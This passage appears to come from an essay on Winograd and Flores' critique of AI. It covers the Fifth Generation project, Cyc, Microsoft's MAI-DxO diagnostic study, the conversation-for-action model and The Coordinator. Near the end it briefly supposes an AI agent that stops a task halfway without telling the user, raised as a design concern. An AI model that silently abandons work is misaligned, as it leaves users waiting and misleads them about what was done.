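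The more distant evaluators were more critical. Hervé Gallaire, who had been the first head of a European laboratory with similar aims, wrote in his *Report on FGCS Project* that the scientific success was beyond dispute and that he had never believed in large parts of the "grand plan". Even so, he had expected some real use by the end, and he saw little. Michard, who had no earlier direct contact with ICOT, admired the machine and its language in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), but thought that people had developed similar applications elsewhere on ordinary computers.

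Defenders later argued that critics had judged the project by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, hold that the goal was basic research for the benefit of the international community, never commercial advantage. This is a fair answer to complaints about sales, but not to complaints about what the machines could do, because Moto-oka had promised much more than research papers.

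### Whether the project failed for the book's reasons

The hardware market explains much of the disappointment. ICOT designed special-purpose machines while manufacturers elsewhere were making general-purpose processors faster every year, and ordinary workstations soon overtook ICOT's machines. An engineer could have predicted this without the argument Winograd and Flores drew from Heidegger.

To make its parallel machines work, the project also had to give up part of the logic it had chosen to connect them with knowledge. An ordinary logic program tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. A KL1 program commits to a rule once its opening conditions hold, and drops the alternatives. This makes it much easier to run many processes at once, but the program may miss an answer that follows from its own statements.

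Neither problem explains why the project never produced open conversation. Processors are now thousands of times faster and parallel machines are everywhere, but nobody has produced open conversation by writing down facts and rules of inference. Language models do produce it, and they run on many processors working in parallel. The Japanese planners were therefore right to choose parallel machines but wrong about where the knowledge would come from, a point on which Winograd and Flores had the better reasons.

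The project was still a poor test of those reasons, because ICOT spent most of its effort on machines and system software and did little work on a large store of everyday knowledge. Lenat's Cyc is a better test. He began it in the 1980s at MCC, an American research consortium set up in response to the Japanese challenge, and his staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it couldn't converse freely either.

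### Diagnosis without hand-written rules

Feigenbaum later described the change in method at the Computer History Museum meeting. When his group wanted a doctor's knowledge, he said, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust". The gold bar was a specialist's judgement, written as rules. His group wrote about 400 rules for a program on lung disease and looked at some 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation. The gold dust was labelled examples, of which a neural network might need 100,000. In the 1980s nobody had that many examples or enough computing power to use them.

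In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that runs on language models. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. MYCIN also asked questions, but only those its hand-written rules called for.

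One patient had fallen repeatedly over several months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and had lost teeth. According to the Chinese technology column 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's gastric bypass and low-fruit diet. It identified scurvy as a possible cause and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

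This is very close to what Winograd said a program could not do. MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles, one of which is to look for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. Microsoft's designers foresaw that a diagnostician might settle on an answer too early, but they wrote no rule about gums, fruit or scurvy. The roles account for only part of the result, since much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report on the study.

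The comparison somewhat favors the system because, as Сизов also points out, hard cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, while the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better and mentions a planned hospital study.

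None of this refutes Winograd's doubt about programs made of hand-written rules, since MAI-DxO is not one. His doubt can now be extended to machines in general only for problems that don't arrive as cases. Every patient in the journal's set had a disease that somebody had eventually identified, and MAI-DxO had to name it. A man who comes to the emergency department with stomach pains every Friday may have no disease and may be afraid to go home for the weekend. A good doctor sometimes notices this and stops ordering tests, but nobody has yet shown how often MAI-DxO would do the same.

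## The proposal to build tools for human action

Winograd and Flores would leave it to people to judge what the man with the Friday stomach pains needs. In chapters 11 and 12 of their book, on management and software design, they ask what would help people work together. Their answer follows from step 6 of the argument about language. Because a program cannot take on commitments, it should not be a speaker or listener in a conversation, but it can still help by carrying a request to the right person and recording who promised what.

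In *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, Winograd (1987) describes a nurse who calls the hospital pharmacy, asks which drugs are available and orders one. Winograd focuses on the order and the conversations before and after it, whereas a designer who thinks of office work as information processing will notice the database of drugs and the rules for choosing among them. Even with a perfect database, the nurse may wait hours for the pharmacy to send the drug.

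### Where rules are enough

Winograd and Flores did not object to calculation. They use "systematic domain" for an area of practice, such as bookkeeping, that is so regular that people can fix its objects and rules in advance and apply them without interpreting each case afresh. If a shopkeeper enters takings of £4,200 and costs of £3,900 in a spreadsheet, it shows a profit of £300. If she corrects the costs to £4,000, the profit falls to £200, whatever else anyone knows about the shop. The spreadsheet is still blind, since it has no place for the fact that her brother worked unpaid all December. But she knows this, so she will not take the £200 as proof that the shop can afford to hire someone.

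People make these domains and can outgrow them. Winograd imagines a hospital form with a fixed list of diets, such as "no salt" and "diabetic". The dieticians then begin to limit cholesterol. Adding "low cholesterol" to the list would not be enough, because a diabetic patient may need that diet too. The staff have to work around the form until somebody redesigns it.

### One request from start to finish

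Most office talk lacks the regular structure of bookkeeping, but Winograd and Flores thought that conversations in which one person asks another to do something had one. The request can be about anything, but the two people have only a few possible moves. Winograd and Flores drew these moves as a diagram of states and called it the conversation for action.

Suppose Maria, a sales manager, has a meeting on Thursday. On Monday she asks Tom in accounts for last quarter's sales by region. Tom can promise the figures, refuse, or make a counter-offer, and Maria can withdraw the request while she waits. He cannot get the regional breakdown before Friday, so he offers the national total by Wednesday evening. Maria can accept this, propose something else or give up. She accepts, so Tom has promised the national total instead of the regional figures she first asked for.

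On Wednesday afternoon Tom reports that the total is ready. This does not finish the conversation, because Maria must still declare that she is satisfied. She sees that he counted orders that customers later returned, so she declines the report, and the conversation goes back to where it stood after his promise. Tom takes out the returned orders and reports again. Maria accepts, and the conversation ends with neither waiting for the other.

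Tom might have fallen ill on Tuesday and cancelled his promise, or Maria might have withdrawn her request because the chairman had called off the meeting. Either act would have completed the conversation, in Winograd's terms, although nobody had satisfied the request.

Neither Maria nor Tom had mentioned returned orders on Monday. What satisfies a request depends on shared background, as the meaning of "water" did in the conversation about the refrigerator, and they sort it out by talking. The diagram leaves out how Tom adds up the sales, and Winograd says that it does not model what either person is thinking. Silence can also count as a move. If Maria says nothing for a week after the second report, Tom can assume that she is satisfied.

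### The Coordinator

Flores's company, Action Technologies, built this model into The Coordinator, an electronic mail program for IBM personal computers. To write to Tom, Maria first chose what kind of conversation she was opening, such as a "Request" or an "Offer". After she typed her message, the program prompted her for optional dates for Tom's reply, the finished work and a reminder. Tom's menu then contained "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Report-completion", the last in case he had already done the job. If he chose "Promise", the program supplied the sentence "I promise to do as you request", and Winograd found that a surprising number of messages needed nothing more. Once Tom had promised, "Cancel" replaced "Decline" in his menu.

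The program worked only with the messages' labels and dates and did not interpret their text. A request could therefore be the single word "Noon?" if the two people often had lunch together. From the labels and dates, the program could show Maria every open promise or show Tom everything due on Wednesday. In effect, its designers had found a small systematic domain inside ordinary conversation and left interpreting the messages to the users.

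There is little evidence on how well The Coordinator worked. Winograd writes that it improved people's effectiveness "in a variety of settings", but he gives no measurements, and his co-author's company was selling it. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, cites less favorable reports, including a 1986 field experiment by Johnson and colleagues and work by Bullen and Bennett (1990) on groupware (software for people who work together). She takes these reports to show that users adopted the parts of the program that suited them and ignored the rest. She suggests that The Coordinator may have succeeded, where it did, because people could adapt it to their own purposes. If she is right, its sales are poor evidence for the theory behind it.

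In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) looks back on several years of The Coordinator and its successors and reports much more success with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. This is easy to believe, since a change order already goes through a fixed series of approvals, usually on paper forms, whereas researchers often talk because they don't yet know what they want from each other.

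### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Suchman objected mainly to the labels. In the journal version of her paper, Suchman (1994) argues that building software on speech act theory brings "an agenda of discipline and control". She thinks categories are a means of controlling people, particularly when somebody else has chosen them. In an example she takes from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, adults classify young people as "teenagers", but some of the young people call themselves "hotrodders", after their cars, and decide for themselves who counts as one. Office workers already have elaborate ways of asking, agreeing and putting things off, and the Coordinator replaces them with a short official list chosen by other people. It also keeps a record of everyone's promises, which Suchman compares to a bookkeeper's ledger of accounts paid and outstanding.

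The designers had already conceded part of this. Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, report that some new users found the program regimented and that critics had called it "missionary software". People could send a "free-form" message instead. But because "Request" was on the same menu, choosing "free-form" suggested that the sender was not requesting anything, so users could not hint at a request and see how the other person responded. The word "request" was also a problem in some places. The programmers who adapted the system to Italian were advised to avoid the usual term because "only the government requests".

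Flores and colleagues also found that The Coordinator worked best where people were confident of their position and knew which requests they could safely refuse. Suchman noticed that this fits badly with their promise to bring order to a "panicked, confused atmosphere". The program was therefore least suited to the people she was most worried about. If Tom is on probation and Maria is his boss, "Decline" is still on his menu, but he is unlikely to choose it. If he then misses the Wednesday deadline, there is a dated record of his promise.

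Winograd replied that Suchman had mistaken a record-keeping structure for a theory of everything people do when they talk. He told a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting money in when he sold something and taking it out when he bought something. This worked until the business grew and he needed proper books. Similarly, a company with 10,000 employees around the world cannot run on personal acquaintance, and for Winograd the question was "not whether to impose standardized regimes, but how to do so appropriately". He agreed with Suchman that explicit labels suit some workplaces better than others, and that the people who do the work must help design the system.

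The comparison with bookkeeping is persuasive for change orders but much less so for everyday office talk. A ledger records a payment that somebody has already made, and the amount is the same whoever records it. If Maria remarks that it would be good to see the regional figures, this may not be a request until Tom takes it as one, and she may prefer to leave that open. Labelling her remark a request would change what she had said. In a further response, Suchman emphasised who gets to define the categories and "what work they are doing for whom". Winograd's offer to involve the workers partly answers this, and Action Technologies later sold a graphical tool that let staff help lay out their own procedures. However, the first program came with a ready-made menu of speech acts.

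### The program's own blindness

By the book's definition, The Coordinator was blind too. Winograd had acknowledged this in 1987, when he listed matters his approach did not capture, including authority, conflict and personal relations. His best example comes from Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward for children with breathing problems. One day the nurses' check of their medicine records lasted from 9.30 until 13.25, although they spent at most half an hour working on the papers. Most of that half-hour went on small conversations the papers had prompted, such as about a forgotten test or a medicine that had not arrived. Automating the check would have saved most of the morning, but it might also have eliminated the conversations. Winograd thought a designer could make room for them in some other way, once somebody had noticed that they mattered.

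This kind of blindness usually does less harm than a missing rule in an expert system, because the people at each end can telephone each other. But if Maria judges Tom by his list of overdue promises, agreeing on a Friday deadline by telephone will not help him unless one of them enters the new date.

In 2006 *Communications of the ACM* looked back on two decades of this approach to design, by then known as the "language-action perspective". The introduction, part of which appears in *Two Decades Of The Language-action Perspective* (2013), credits the conversation for action with a significant contribution to research on computer-supported work. It also grants Suchman that the approach had "a slightly rationalistic bias". This is an awkward admission because the method began as a revolt against the rationalistic tradition, and "slightly" seems generous, since the software required people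 to sort their messages into categories fixed in advance. The approach had also not spread very far. At a conference in 2004, the information systems researcher Kalle Lyytinen had asked why it was still outside the mainstream.

The same introduction repeats the book's verdict on AI. In a passage reproduced in *Expert behaviour and machines* (2013), it restates the argument from context and commitment and concludes that computers have "no hope of becoming experts".

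### When the machine accepts the request

Maria could now send Monday's request to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks. A good agent would ask whether to leave out returned orders, which Tom didn't think to do. It could tell her that the regional figures are not ready, offer the national total, produce it and report back. These are all Tom's moves in the diagram, and since the diagram doesn't describe anyone's thoughts, a machine could take his place. The Coordinator's designers were right to leave all the interpretation to people, because no program of the time could reliably tell a request from a passing remark, as language models now can.

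Maria can rely on an agent's promise if the agent does what it promises often enough, whether or not it is committed in the full sense. She will still want the old reminder dates, because the agent might stop halfway without telling her and leave her waiting for figures that nobody is preparing.

The report of completion needs the most care. Part of it falls in a systematic domain, since another program can check the total against the ledger. But whether these are the right figures for Thursday depends on what Maria intends to argue at the meeting, and she may not have told anyone. In the conversation for action, whoever made the request decides whether the result is satisfactory. This looks like a good rule for agents too. A second agent may check the sums, but it should not accept the work on Maria's behalf. The rule is harder to follow when an agent passes parts of the job to other agents.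 Each may report to the next and have its work accepted, while all of them repeat a misunderstanding from Monday's message.

Language models also strengthen Suchman's objection. Users of The Coordinator at least chose the label "Request" themselves. A model that reads a firm's mail could turn Maria's remark about the regional figures into a task for Tom with a due date, although she never asked for it and he never agreed to it.

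Winograd and Flores recommended tools partly because they thought the alternative, an intelligent machine, was impossible. An agent fits neither side of that choice, because Maria uses it as a tool but it also makes moves in her conversation. She can decide for each request which moves to give it. She might let an agent promise and deliver a sales total, but ask Tom to tell a salesman that the company is closing his region.
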